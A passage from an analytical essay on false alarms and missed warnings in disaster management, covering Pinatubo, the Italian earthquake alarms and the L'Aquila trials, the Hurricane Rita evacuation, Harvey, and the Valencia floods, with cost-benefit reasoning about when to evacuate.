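The circles did not follow the team's hazard map, which showed that some valleys were much more dangerous than others. A regional civil defence director had told the scientists that a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be easiest to understand. But the circles also led some people to flee unnecessarily and take up transport that others needed. The final circle included the city of Olongapo. Its mayor asked geologists for advice, but they could only guess because the volcano was hidden and their instruments had been destroyed. The mayor decided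 not to evacuate the city.

By the end of 14 June, 45,000 to 50,000 people were in camps, in addition to those who had left Clark. Punongbayan and colleagues put the death toll at 200 to 300 and estimate that more than 20,000 of the evacuees would certainly have died if they had stayed. Newhall later put the toll at about 400. Most of the victims died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon's rain. The scientists had warned about the typhoon and the ash, but they had treated ashfall more as a nuisance than as a deadly danger.

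The warnings did not reach everyone. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports a survey of 234 people conducted after the eruption. Of those surveyed, 29 percent had learned of the danger only when they saw the explosions on 12 June.

In July 1992 new lava began to rise inside Pinatubo's crater, and PHIVOLCS returned to alert level 5 because this was technically an eruption. It kept the alert there for months, although residents could see nothing happening. Punongbayan and colleagues think this probably cost them some of the trust they had earned in 1991. In December 1992 they changed the alert scheme so that only a dangerous explosive eruption would count as level 5.

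### Why the outcomes differed

The cost of evacuation does not explain why the authorities acted at Pinatubo and waited at Armero. At Guadeloupe's cost per person, moving about 64,500 people at Pinatubo would have cost roughly $300 million. If that saved 20,000 lives worth $1 million each, the social threshold was about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.6 percent at Armero. Both thresholds are crude, but on the same assumptions, evacuation was justified at a lower probability at Armero.

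By the end, the evidence was clearer at Pinatubo than at Ruiz. In the second half of May, Pinatubo's sulphur dioxide output rose tenfold, which the team took as a sign of rising magma. Earthquakes and ash emissions increased in early June, and the explosions of 12 June happened in clear weather, so sceptics could see them. At Ruiz, the explosion that should have alarmed everyone came only hours before the disaster, and darkness and a storm hid what followed. But the Colombian hazard map was accurate, and the first evacuation at Pinatubo began in April, before anyone knew whether magma was involved.

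Authority was also clearer in the Philippines. One person set the alert level, and the officials who had to respond had already discussed what they would do. The US Air Force could evacuate Clark without waiting for local politicians. In Tolima, the regional committee, the Red Cross and Civil Defence all took some part in the decision to evacuate Armero, but none of them made sure someone in the town would carry it out.

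Luck mattered too. Newhall points out that the magma under Pinatubo could have stalled at any time until the end of May. The first magma to emerge had lost much of its gas, so it formed a small dome and did not explode immediately, which gave people several more days to leave. The observers' mistakes also helped, because false sightings contributed to the move to level 3 and triggered the move to level 5. The scientists in Guadeloupe also made a mistake when they took clay for fresh glass, but theirs did not help them.

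Punongbayan and colleagues concluded that they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up preparations for evacuation. Their conclusion is reasonable, because they became confident that Pinatubo would erupt soon only on 6 June, six days before the large explosions began. But they wrote after the eruption had proved them right. If the magma had stalled in May, Punongbayan might have lost his job over the same warnings.

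## Italian earthquake alarms of 1985, 2009 and 2013

The scientists at Pinatubo worried about their jobs and reputations. In Italy, people who speak publicly about earthquakes also have to worry about being prosecuted for causing needless alarm. In 2012 an Italian court also convicted seven men of manslaughter for making people feel too safe. After moderate shocks, Italian officials raised the alarm in 1985, reassured local people in 2009 and raised the alarm again in 2013. Each of the later two decisions may have been an overcorrection for the one before, but the evidence for this is uneven.

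### The alarm of January 1985

On the morning of 23 January 1985 a shock of magnitude 4.2 hit the Garfagnana, a hilly district of northern Tuscany. An earthquake of magnitude 6.4 had destroyed more than 100 buildings there in 1920. Seismologists at the national geophysics institute compared the new shock with the district's past earthquakes. The institute's vice-president, Calvino Gasparini, told l'Unità (1985), the Communist Party's newspaper, that they could not be sure of another shock but thought one probable. The seismologists informed the Civil Protection ministry and its expert panel, the Major Risks Commission, which the volcanologist Franco Barberi chaired.

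At about a quarter past eight that evening, a television newsreader announced that a dangerous shock was possible within 48 hours and named ten municipalities. Gasparini said that Italy had never issued an earthquake alarm before, and the inexperience was evident. The prefect of Modena had known about the alarm for almost an hour but was still discussing how to warn two mountain towns when the news aired, so their mayors learned of it from the broadcast. One of them said that with even a few minutes' notice he could have opened the town hall to give people somewhere to go.

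Civil Protection told residents of old or badly maintained houses to stay out of them, and told everyone else to be ready to leave. Thousands of people got into their cars and jammed the narrow roads in rain and fog. The next day l'Unità reported that the alarm covered about 35,000 people. Blitz Quotidiano (2013), an Italian news site, wrote that the minister for Civil Protection, Giuseppe Zamberletti, had evacuated 100,000. The lower figure dates from the time and fits ten small municipalities, but it is the population of the area, not the number who left, who also included people from neighbouring towns.

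The only earthquake that followed was a very slight shock the next afternoon. Zamberletti had said during the night that he would rather give ten false alarms than witness more catastrophes, and that he could not have acted differently after hearing from the experts. A day later, his ministry told l'Unità that it would do the same if the same conditions arose again.

On 25 January a magistrate in Modena, Luigi Persico, opened an inquiry, limited to that province, into whether the alarm amounted to *procurato allarme*, the crime of causing false alarm. According to l'Unità's *«Terremoto probabile»: l'allarme è reato?* (1985), he was less interested in whether officials should have announced the danger than in whether they had done everything possible to avoid panic. That was a fair question, since the announcement had surprised the mayors. People later remembered the episode more simply. In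 Blitz Quotidiano's version, Zamberletti was accused of causing false alarm, and critics attacked Enzo Boschi, the head of the geophysics institute, for warning him.

### A field that nobody wanted to fund

Albarello (2015), in *State of the art on short-term earthquake forecasting and preparation in Italy*, argued that the reaction to the 1985 alarm had helped to end organised research on short-term forecasting. The alarm disrupted normal life and led to a dramatic public debate, with legal consequences for scientists and authorities. Afterwards the word "forecasting" became somewhat "impolite", and Italy neither planned a coordinated research project on the subject nor gave it significant funding.

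Albarello gives two other causes, which may have mattered more. The research had produced few good results, and most Western countries were losing interest in it. In California, scientists had spent the 1980s waiting at Parkfield for a predicted earthquake that did not arrive. Albarello was also introducing the results of a new forecasting project, so he had a reason to describe the previous decades as a mistake. Some work did continue, and in 1988 the engineers Giuseppe Grandori and Elisa Guagenti, with a colleague, published estimates of how often a moderate Italian shock leads to a strong earthquake.

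Albarello argues that once seismologists started telling the public that earthquakes could not be forecast, they left forecasting to "enthusiastic volunteers" whose methods nobody checked. One of those volunteers became famous in 2009.

### The tremors at L'Aquila

In the first three months of 2009, small earthquakes, none stronger than about magnitude 2.7, kept shaking the area around L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani believed he could predict earthquakes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and he predicted one that did not come. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Civil Protection, then reported him to the courts for causing false alarm and spoke of "imbeciles" who enjoy spreading false news, according to Discover's *Scientist Smackdown*. Giuliani came under investigation eight days before the destructive L'Aquila earthquake,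 Blitz Quotidiano reported. Officials in Abruzzo therefore had a recent reminder that a false alarm could lead to prosecution.

On 30 March the tremors jumped to about magnitude 4. Bertolaso called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission in L'Aquila for the next day. Barberi was now its acting president, and Boschi, who still headed the geophysics institute, also attended. Both men had been involved in the 1985 alarm.

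*Prevedere i terremoti* (Grandori and Guagenti, 2009) quotes the minutes. Boschi thought a shock like the one that struck the area in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though he could not rule it out absolutely. Barberi asked whether sequences of tremors had preceded strong earthquakes in the past. Claudio Eva, a geophysicist, said that there were few cases to judge from and that recent swarms had not led to large earthquakes. Giulio Selvaggi, who ran the national earthquake centre, said that some recent earthquakes had followed smaller shocks by days or weeks, but that many sequences had not led to a larger shock. Barberi concluded that there was no reason to regard a series of small shocks as the precursor of a strong one, and that any prediction lacked a scientific basis. Like the vaccine experts in 1976, the participants recorded no probabilities.

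Selvaggi's answer doesn't support Barberi's conclusion. If small shocks sometimes come before a strong earthquake, they are a warning sign, even if they are usually misleading.

The public heard a much simpler message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection. In a television interview recorded a few hours before the meeting and broadcast after it, he said the scientific community had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. After the meeting, he and Barberi also gave a press conference that prosecutors later described as reassuring.

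The theory in the interview was wrong because small shocks cannot release the energy of a large earthquake in a few weeks. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take almost 3,000 shocks of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila in the early hours of 6 April 2009. It killed more than 300 people, injured about 1,600 and left some 40,000 homeless.

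Memories of 1985 may have influenced the experts, since Barberi and Boschi had both seen what happened after an alarm with no earthquake. But the minutes that Grandori and Guagenti quote contain no mention of 1985, and by 2009 seismologists in many countries had become sceptical of prediction for scientific reasons. Bertolaso's complaint against Giuliani is better evidence that officials were worried about alarm, though they may have wanted to prevent panic without fearing blame for it.

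### What a 2 percent chance could justify

Grandori and Guagenti call a moderate shock a real precursor with a very high rate of false alarms. In three Italian districts, including the Garfagnana, they had found that a strong earthquake followed about 2 in every 100 such shocks within seven days. The chance of a strong earthquake in an ordinary week was less than 0.02 percent, more than 100 times smaller. The seismologist Lucy Jones had found something similar in southern California. Nobody had calculated the figure for L'Aquila, but Grandori and Guagenti thought it reasonable to assume it was about the same.

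In the Garfagnana in 1985, Gasparini called another shock "probable", and in 2009 De Bernardinis said there was no danger. Both were talking about the days after a shock of about magnitude 4, when the estimated chance of a strong earthquake was roughly 2 percent.

Officials could not sensibly raise a full alarm every time this happened. About half of all strong earthquakes come without a moderate shock beforehand. So for every 100 alarms, officials could expect 2 justified alarms and 98 false ones, along with 2 strong earthquakes that nobody had warned of. Grandori and Guagenti measure a warning system by dividing its successes by its failures, which here gives

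2/(98 + 2) = 0.02.

They do not consider that satisfactory.

Evacuation also looks doubtful by the rule p > C/L. L'Aquila had about 70,000 residents. Suppose a strong earthquake would kill 300 of them and a week's evacuation would save them all. If the chance of that earthquake is 2 percent, evacuating saves six lives on average. At $1 million per life, the evacuation is worthwhile only if it costs less than $6 million, or about $86 per resident. At $10 million per life, the limit is about $860 per resident. Housing a whole city for a week and closing its businesses would surely cost more than the lower figure, and possibly more than the higher one. The figure of 300 deaths comes from hindsight, and a worse earthquake would have justified spending more.

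None of this justifies telling people that they were safe. On the same assumptions, the average resident had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being killed that week. The risk was higher for someone in an old stone house, and higher still if the recent tremors had already cracked it. That person could avoid most of the danger by sleeping in the car, though they would probably sleep badly. This could be a reasonable choice for a frightened resident even if evacuating the whole city did not make sense.

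In 1920, a shock of about magnitude 4 frightened many people in the Garfagnana into sleeping outdoors the night before the big earthquake, which is the main reason that relatively few people there died. No official seems to have told them to do it. Grandori and Guagenti accept that the commission could legitimately decide against an alarm in 2009, but they find it inexplicable that the commission and Civil Protection discouraged precautions that residents were already taking.

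De Bernardinis's reassurance would usually have been right, because a strong earthquake would have followed only about one in fifty such shocks. But the other 49 times it would have brought people little more than some calm and better sleep, and the one failure could have led to many deaths. He could also have calmed people without saying there was no danger, by telling them that a strong earthquake was unlikely that week but much more likely than usual, and that anyone in a weak building might prefer to sleep elsewhere.

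Grandori and Guagenti go further and say that the commission ignored several reasons for an alarm. In 1995 Boschi himself had co-written a study that ranked the L'Aquila area first among 20 Italian regions for its chance of a strong earthquake by 2015. Mauro Dolce, who ran Civil Protection's seismic risk office, told the meeting that the tremors had damaged buildings. Since residents were already anxious, they argue, a calm warning would have done almost no harm. Officials could have chosen assembly points, planned how to move hospital patients and disabled people, brought in rescue equipment and perhaps advised people to leave damaged houses.

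I think "almost nothing" is too optimistic. Officials in 1985 also meant to give precise instructions, and the result was a traffic jam in the fog. But they had announced the danger on television without preparation, and a warning that the mayors helped plan might have gone much better. Grandori and Guagenti wrote after the earthquake, which may have made the case for a warning look stronger to them, but their main number predates the earthquake by two decades.

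Their paper also shows why a reliable radon method would matter. A moderate shock raises the chance of an earthquake to only 2 percent. A second, independent sign that was equally informative would multiply the odds by a similar factor, and the two signs together would mean a 62.5 percent chance. Even then, three out of four strong earthquakes would arrive without both signs. The example was hypothetical, and nobody had shown that radon was that informative. Other researchers attributed any match between Giuliani's predictions and the earthquake to chance.

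### The manslaughter trials

In October 2012, after a trial lasting 13 months, Judge Marco Billi convicted Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Eva, Dolce, De Bernardinis and Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer, of manslaughter. He sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for.

Prosecutors accused the seven experts of reassuring people with "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory" information about the danger, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. They said that because of it, 29 people stayed at home on the night of the earthquake when they would otherwise have gone outside. An expert who had said nothing in public, or who had said that the risk was low but higher than usual, would not fit that accusation. People often described the conviction instead as a punishment for failing to predict an earthquake or to warn of one. Blitz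 Quotidiano, for example, wrote that the court had convicted the experts over a "missed alarm".

In 943 pages of reasons, Billi wrote that the defendants had consciously and uncritically taken part in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered. On this view, the scientists were responsible for the message because they had lent their authority to it.

Causation was the hardest part of the case. For each victim, a court had to decide whether the person had heard the reassurance, had stayed inside because of it, and would have survived outdoors. The victims could no longer explain their decisions, and people also stay indoors because it is cold or they are tired after weeks of tremors. The defence argued on appeal that nobody had shown a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did, that the scientists were not responsible for what De Bernardinis said, and that their own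 opinions had been correct.

On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted all the defendants except De Bernardinis. They upheld his conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him of the other 16 and cut his sentence to two years. His statements were the same in every case, so the difference was presumably how well the evidence connected them to each victim's decision to stay at home. This was a much narrower basis for liability than Billi had used, because a general claim that officials had created a false sense of security was no longer enough.

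Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015. According to the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), which Boschi had led, the court rejected the appeals of the prosecution and the victims' families and agreed that for these six the crime "did not exist". De Bernardinis's two-year sentence stood.

Jones, whose Californian figures support the 2 percent estimate, thought the appeal judges had reached the right result. She told Physics World that the scientists' analysis of the hazard was technically correct. Grandori and Guagenti had called the commission's conclusion scientifically rash. The two views are compatible if Jones meant the long-term hazard. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the colour for the highest danger. Barberi's claim that small shocks were no kind of precursor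 is much harder to defend, but a scientific mistake at a meeting falls far short of manslaughter. Jones also warned seismologists not to treat the acquittals as approval of how they worked, because they needed to take responsibility for how others communicated their findings.

In October 2022 a civil court judge in L'Aquila ruled on an apartment building collapse that had killed 24 people. She found the victims 30 percent at fault because they had stayed in bed after two more shocks that night, and she reduced the damages accordingly. She divided the rest of the fault between the builder's heirs and two government ministries.

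The civil ruling is in tension with De Bernardinis's conviction. The criminal judges accepted that some residents stayed indoors because an official had reassured them, while the civil judge treated staying indoors as careless. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they did not concern the same group of victims and the last two shocks, which came days after the interview, gave residents new information. But anyone who believed that small shocks were harmlessly discharging energy would have taken two more as good news, so it seems unfair to blame people for drawing the conclusion an official had suggested to them.

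### The Garfagnana alert of 2013

On 25 January 2013, three months after Billi's verdict, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake hit the Garfagnana, and smaller tremors followed for a week. On 31 January INGV sent Civil Protection an assessment of how the sequence might develop. Civil Protection passed a warning to the regions, and the province of Lucca told mayors that more shocks were possible near Castelnuovo di Garfagnana in the next few hours.

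The mayor of Castelnuovo received the warning at nine in the evening, according to Barga News (2013). At 10.19 he advised residents on Twitter to "sleep away from home", and he then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes after the tweet, the mayor of nearby Barga suggested that people leave tall or unsafe buildings. Blitz Quotidiano reported that municipal police in Gallicano ordered an evacuation through megaphones, but the president of the province later said that nobody had issued evacuation orders. One Barga resident told BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* that she had received a message that read only "Evacuate".

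At three in the morning Civil Protection circulated a clarification from INGV. The institute said it had not forecast any strong earthquake and had only assessed how the sequence might evolve. USB's *Per una protezione, veramente civile* (2013), a leaflet from a firefighters' union, reprints a television report containing the clarification. Nothing happened overnight. In the morning Civil Protection stressed that it was the mayors who had decided to evacuate.

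Franco Gabrielli, who had replaced Bertolaso at Civil Protection, called the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, told BBC News that scientists were protecting themselves. She said that if they thought a risk lay between zero and 40 percent, they would now report 40, even if they believed it was closer to zero. She attributed this more to the trial itself than to the verdict.

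If she was right, this was a strange overcorrection, because the court had convicted the experts of giving false reassurance, which they could have avoided by describing the risk honestly. But many people misread the verdict as punishment for a missed warning, and officials who read it that way would conclude that it was safest to raise the alarm more often. That misreading may have influenced them more than the verdict itself.

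Gabrielli and Maffini's accounts are weak evidence, though, because two of the convicted men had worked for Civil Protection and blaming the judges drew attention away from the agency's part in the confusion. Gabrielli had signed the warning himself, and the firefighters' union asked why nobody was reporting him for causing false alarm. INGV's president, Stefano Gresta, agreed that the convictions had made scientists more careful, but he said they now understood that they should limit themselves to their results and interpretations. His account fits the 3 a.m. clarification, in which INGV denied having made a forecast, but not Maffini's picture of scientists who exaggerate the danger to protect themselves.

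Gresta thought the message had gone wrong as it passed between levels of government, and the sequence of messages supports him. An assessment of how some tremors might develop became a warning of possible shocks, then advice to sleep elsewhere, and finally, on one resident's phone, an instruction to evacuate. The warnings that reached residents gave no probability, so each person who passed the message on could make it stronger without contradicting anyone. This could have happened without the trial, but fear of prosecution may also have made the mayors less willing to tone the message down. One mayor said, "We could not do otherwise," which could mean that he feared the courts or that he took the warning seriously.

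Two deadly earthquakes in Emilia, the region next to Tuscany, offer another explanation for the 2013 alarm. After the first, on 20 May 2012, the Major Risks Commission made no public statement, according to an opinion article in Blitz Quotidiano, and on 29 May a second earthquake killed more people than the first. On 8 June the prime minister, Mario Monti, publicly warned of another strong shock, which did not come. The article is hostile to the commission, but the date of Monti's warning shows that Italian officials were already issuing public warnings four months before the L'Aquila verdict. They could have learned from Emilia alone that a second earthquake can be worse than the first. This objection weakens Gabrielli's version more than Maffini's, because the trial had begun in 2011, before the Emilia earthquakes.

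The 1985 alarm is the best reason to doubt that the 2013 alarm depended on the convictions. It covered much of the same district after a weaker shock, before any Italian scientist had been tried for reassuring people. Some kind of warning was reasonable in 2013, because the shock of 25 January was stronger than those that preceded the 1985 and 2009 decisions, and the alert came within seven days of it, when the chance of a strong earthquake was still well above normal. The convictions may help to explain why the mayors went as far as emptying buildings, but no mayor is on record saying so.

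On 21 June 2013 a strong earthquake, of magnitude 5.3 according to L'Unità (2013), struck between the Garfagnana and the neighbouring Lunigiana. It came almost five months after the alert, far too late to justify that night's evacuation. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Gabrielli visited the epicentre and announced that his agency was seeking the prosecution of people who caused alarm, including those who published times for future shocks online. On 1 February, the day after the Garfagnana evacuations, he had blamed a court for making officials too quick to raise the alarm, but unofficial forecasters like Giuliani still risked prosecution for doing so.

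## The Hurricane Rita evacuation after Katrina

Years passed between the Italian earthquake alarms, so officials had many reasons besides the last punishment to change their behaviour. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the United States only 26 days apart. Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005, after a disastrously late evacuation. Rita came ashore near the Texas–Louisiana border on 24 September, after an enormous early evacuation that killed far more people than the storm did.

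### The late order in New Orleans

Mayor Ray Nagin called for a voluntary evacuation of New Orleans on 27 August. He made it mandatory the next morning, less than a day before Katrina made landfall. The hurricane killed at least 986 people, according to *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States*. A congressional committee later blamed Nagin and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, for the delay.

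The penalties did not match that verdict. Michael Brown, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency, resigned on 12 September, but mainly over the slow federal relief effort, not the evacuation order. Nagin won re-election the following May, and Blanco did not run again in 2007. When Texas officials had to decide about Rita, they had not seen anyone lose office for ordering people out too late, but they had just watched weeks of national anger at officials who failed to protect New Orleans.

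### The forecasts and the call to leave

Rita grew from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, in less than 36 hours. According to the National Hurricane Center's official account, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006), forecasters predicted the storm's path across the Gulf of Mexico quite accurately on 18 and 19 September. On the 20th the tracks predicted by their computer models shifted south, and for two days the official forecasts predicted that Rita would turn towards the northwest later than it did. The model tracks shifted back early on the 22nd.

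Texas officials made their main appeals for evacuation on 21 September, when forecasts still put the storm too far south. Governor Rick Perry told everyone on the coast between Beaumont and Corpus Christi to leave, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015). That is about 480 kilometres of coastline. The same day, Houston's mayor, Bill White, said, "Don't follow the example of New Orleans and think someone's going to get you."

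The storm weakened to Category 3 and came ashore about 115 kilometres east of Galveston, an island city near Houston. Forecasts of Rita's position two days ahead were off by about 170 kilometres on average, much less than the usual error of about 255. So when people in Galveston had to start driving, even a good forecast could not have ruled out a direct hit.

### More than two million people on the road

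Nobody knows exactly how many people left. Knabb and colleagues cite media reports that the number in Texas could have exceeded two million. The Texas Tribune reports more than three million, and Click2Houston's *Hurricane Rita* (2013) gives a range of 2.7 million to 3.7 million for the Houston area alone. The number whom officials had told to leave is even less certain, because Perry's appeal covered a stretch of coast rather than listing zones. But the Texas Tribune reports that many evacuees came from communities that did not seem to be at serious risk, which researchers call a shadow evacuation.

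By 22 September traffic was at a standstill on long stretches of the two main interstate highways. Cars broke down or ran out of fuel and blocked the lanes. The lanes into Houston stayed open to inbound traffic for more than a day after the evacuation began, because Texas had not prepared to reverse them quickly. Reversing them meant barricading more than 100 ramps to prevent head-on collisions. One family took 25 hours to reach Dallas, a drive that normally takes less than four.

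The worst single accident happened south of Dallas. A bus carrying 38 passengers from a nursing home near Houston caught fire in its fifteenth hour on the road, and 23 people died, according to The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations*. Investigators at first suspected the right rear brakes. The oxygen canisters that some passengers needed fed the flames, according to US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 23, Nursing Home Evacuee’s Bus Burns, Hurricane Rita, TX*.

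### Counting the deaths

Texas linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the storm arrived. The bus fire killed 23 people and heat exposure killed another 10. At least 40 more people died before landfall from other causes, including road accidents and illnesses in stalled cars. Rita's wind and water directly killed seven people nationwide, including four in Texas who died when trees fell on them or their homes.

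Other counts of the deaths around the evacuation differ widely. Public Health Watch (2026) gives 107. The same figure appeared in a *Houston Chronicle* headline five days after landfall, according to US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas*. The Houston office of the National Weather Service recorded 49. A medical examiner counted 31, according to press coverage quoted on the blog Off the Kuff.

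| Count | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| State of Texas | All deaths linked to Rita | 139 |
| Public Health Watch | Evacuation deaths | 107 |
| Knabb and colleagues | Indirect deaths in Texas | At least 55 |
| National Weather Service, Houston | Evacuation deaths in the Houston area, before and after landfall | 49 |
| Harris County medical examiner | Local deaths, without the bus fire | 31 |

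Death counts differ partly because they cover different areas and days. Some also include deaths after the storm that were unrelated to traffic, such as those of six people in Beaumont who died of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator indoors.

It is hard to determine which deaths the evacuation caused. Firehouse's *Number of Deaths Related to Rita Difficult to Determine* quotes one official as saying of people who had died in hot, stalled cars, "Who's to say whether they would have died at home." At ordinary American death rates, about 90 to 130 people in a population of two to three million would die over any two days. Many of the sickest people were in hospital rather than on the roads, but some evacuees would have died that week wherever they were. Attributing every roadside heart attack to the evacuation therefore overstates the toll, but heat and exhaustion can kill people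 with weak hearts, so counting only crashes and confirmed heatstroke probably understates it.

Even the lower counts far exceed the seven direct deaths from the storm, but this comparison leaves out the people who survived Rita only because they had left. The alarm was false in most of Houston but justified on the Louisiana coast, where the storm surge destroyed almost every building in several Cameron Parish communities. Hurricane Audrey had killed hundreds of people in the same area in 1957. The Lake Charles office of the National Weather Service credits better preparation and a better response to warnings for Rita's much lower death toll.

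### Did Katrina cause the exodus?

People often say that Texas overreacted to Rita because of Katrina. That could mean either that officials told too many people to leave or that too many people left without being told to.

The evidence against the officials is weak. White clearly had New Orleans in mind, but he was using it to persuade people to leave, and he might have wanted them to leave anyway because a Category 5 hurricane was forecast to come ashore roughly at Houston. Knabb and colleagues say the hurricane watches and warnings had to cover such large areas because the storm was large and its track was uncertain.

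Officials had also ordered evacuations on weaker evidence before Katrina. Shapira describes a 1999 example in *Cost of errors of omission and errors of commission in risk management*. As Hurricane Floyd approached Florida, forecasters told the mayor of Miami-Dade County that it would turn north and miss. He ordered a partial evacuation anyway, and the storm did turn north. Shapira thinks most rational people would have made the same decision, but notes that those who pay for a false alarm can become very critical afterwards and may demand compensation.

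There is better evidence that Katrina influenced residents. Darrell Borchardt, a transport researcher, told the Texas Tribune that people had images of New Orleans in their minds and thought the same would happen in Texas. The newspaper's reporters also attributed many of the departures from lower-risk communities to those images. A 2007 article in *Weather and Forecasting* by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues described face-to-face interviews with 120 people on the Texas coast, more than half of whom said Katrina had affected their decision about evacuating. Most of the evacuees did not regret leaving, despite the traffic. The sample was small, and people are not always right about why they did something. The survey also cannot show how many would have stayed at home if Rita had arrived a year earlier, with the same forecast and the same appeal from Perry.

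Some of the evacuees would have been safer staying. If 73 people died among two to three million evacuees, leaving carried a risk of roughly 1 in 30,000. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of a direct hit, which would kill one in 100 of those who stayed on low ground by the sea. Staying there would then carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, so leaving was clearly right. If a direct hit would kill only one in 100,000 people in solid houses inland, staying there would carry a risk of one in a million, and leaving was about 30 times as dangerous. These storm risks are made up, but people on the coast did face more danger than people in inland Houston. The inland evacuees also slowed down everyone behind them, including people who had to escape the surge. The harm an evacuation causes depends on who joins it, and White and Perry could not control that once they had frightened the whole region.

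Texas improved its evacuation plans after Rita and used them in 2008, when more than 1.5 million people fled Hurricane Ike. The average trip took six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 before Rita, and one assessment found seven deaths before landfall. But tens of thousands of people refused orders to leave, and the Texas Tribune reports that memories of Rita influenced many of them. The man who had spent 25 hours driving to Dallas stayed home for Ike. His home flooded with a foot of water, but he said he would probably stay again.

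### Houston stays put for Harvey

Hurricane Harvey came ashore about 250 kilometres southwest of Houston on 25 August 2017, then stalled and dropped around a metre of rain on the Houston area over several days. Mayor Sylvester Turner and Ed Emmett, the head of the Harris County government, did not order a general evacuation. On the day of landfall, Governor Greg Abbott advised people between Corpus Christi and Houston to think hard about leaving even if local officials had not told them to. Houston's officials publicly contradicted him.

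Turner cited Rita when he said that putting millions of people on the roads would create a worse disaster. Planners can map the land that a storm surge floods, but nobody knew in advance which Houston neighbourhoods the rain would flood, and drivers on flooded roads are among the people most likely to drown. Critics replied that thousands of residents ended up waiting for rescue on roofs or in boats.

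About three dozen people died in the Houston area as a direct result of Harvey, most of them by drowning. Moving two million people would have killed about 50 to 75 at the death rate of the Rita evacuation, so Turner's argument looks strong. At the rate of the Ike evacuation, it would have killed about nine. Turner was comparing Harvey with the worst evacuation in the city's history, although Houston had since managed a much safer one. But Ike's evacuees were driving in dry weather away from a threatened coast. Harvey evacuees could have been caught in rising water, and nobody could have told them which parts of the city needed to evacuate first.

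The criticism is more persuasive for particular places. Thousands of houses stood on land that two federal reservoirs, Addicks and Barker, would flood if they filled, and engineers knew where that land was. An early warning to those residents would not have blocked the highways. Treating the decision as a choice between evacuating everyone and evacuating no one left out this option.

Turner's reasoning shows that Rita influenced the Harvey decision, but the decision was not necessarily an overcorrection driven by blame. He cited the deaths on the road, which are a real harm of evacuating and belong in any estimate of C. Someone with no fear of ridicule could have made the same decision. Turner was also re-elected in 2019.

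### The late alert in Valencia

The Valencia floods of October 2024 are a recent case of a missed warning. A red warning from Spain's weather agency, Aemet, took effect in the province at 7.36 in the morning. At midday the regional president, Carlos Mazón, told reporters that the storm was moving away and should weaken by about six in the evening, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026). The phone alert went out at 8.11 in the evening, more than twelve and a half hours after the red warning began and after the ravine that flooded the towns south of the city had overflowed.

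The official death toll in Valencia province has risen to 233, and the judge is still examining six more cases. Another seven people died elsewhere in Spain, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Dos víctimas de la dana siguen desaparecidas dos años después* (2026).

Officials argued about what instructions the alert should include. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that an earlier draft ordered people to stay indoors, but the final message only advised against travel. During the discussion, Mazón's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, texted the emergencies minister, Salomé Pradas, that there should be no confinement. Cuenca says this was not an order. He gave no reason in the message, so it is not evidence that he feared a false alarm.

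Other failures had little to do with blame. The regional government had never used the phone system except in tests. The head of the river authority admitted that he had not reported the rising water at the emergency meeting, although that was his job, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026). Firefighters had stopped watching the ravine before three in the afternoon.

Mazón lost the presidency, and Pradas had already lost her ministry, but two years later no court has tried anyone. Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, are the only suspects. In April 2026 the regional high court confirmed its refusal to investigate Mazón. It also questioned whether anyone could show that the late alert had caused the deaths, which was also the hardest issue in the L'Aquila trials. In October the investigating judge found clear signs that some deaths in the La Torre district were avoidable.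 She has extended her inquiry to April 2027. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* that in November the judge was looking into a failed meeting about the danger at the Forata dam, but declined to investigate the mayors of the flooded towns because they had no legal duty to protect residents in this emergency.

### Spain's phone alerts since the flood

Before the Valencia flood, Spanish politicians had good reason to expect criticism for using the phone alert system. In September 2023 the Madrid region sent an alert before a storm that killed eight people. The leader of the far-right party Vox still wanted such messages sent only to people who asked for them. Andalusia's president, Juanma Moreno, said that a public body must be "very sure" before it warns of extreme danger. *Los mensajes de alerta se multiplican por cinco después de la dana* (El País, 2026)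 reports that Andalusia sent no alerts before the flood and 21 in the fifteen months after it.

Spain's regional governments sent 45 alerts in the twenty months before the flood and 214 in the fifteen months starting that day, so the monthly rate rose about sixfold. The total reached 534 by mid-September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Un experto aboga por "afinar" el Es-Alert* (2026). Caballero and Galán (2026), in *Un país en alerta*, count 47 more in the first nineteen days of October, all for rain.

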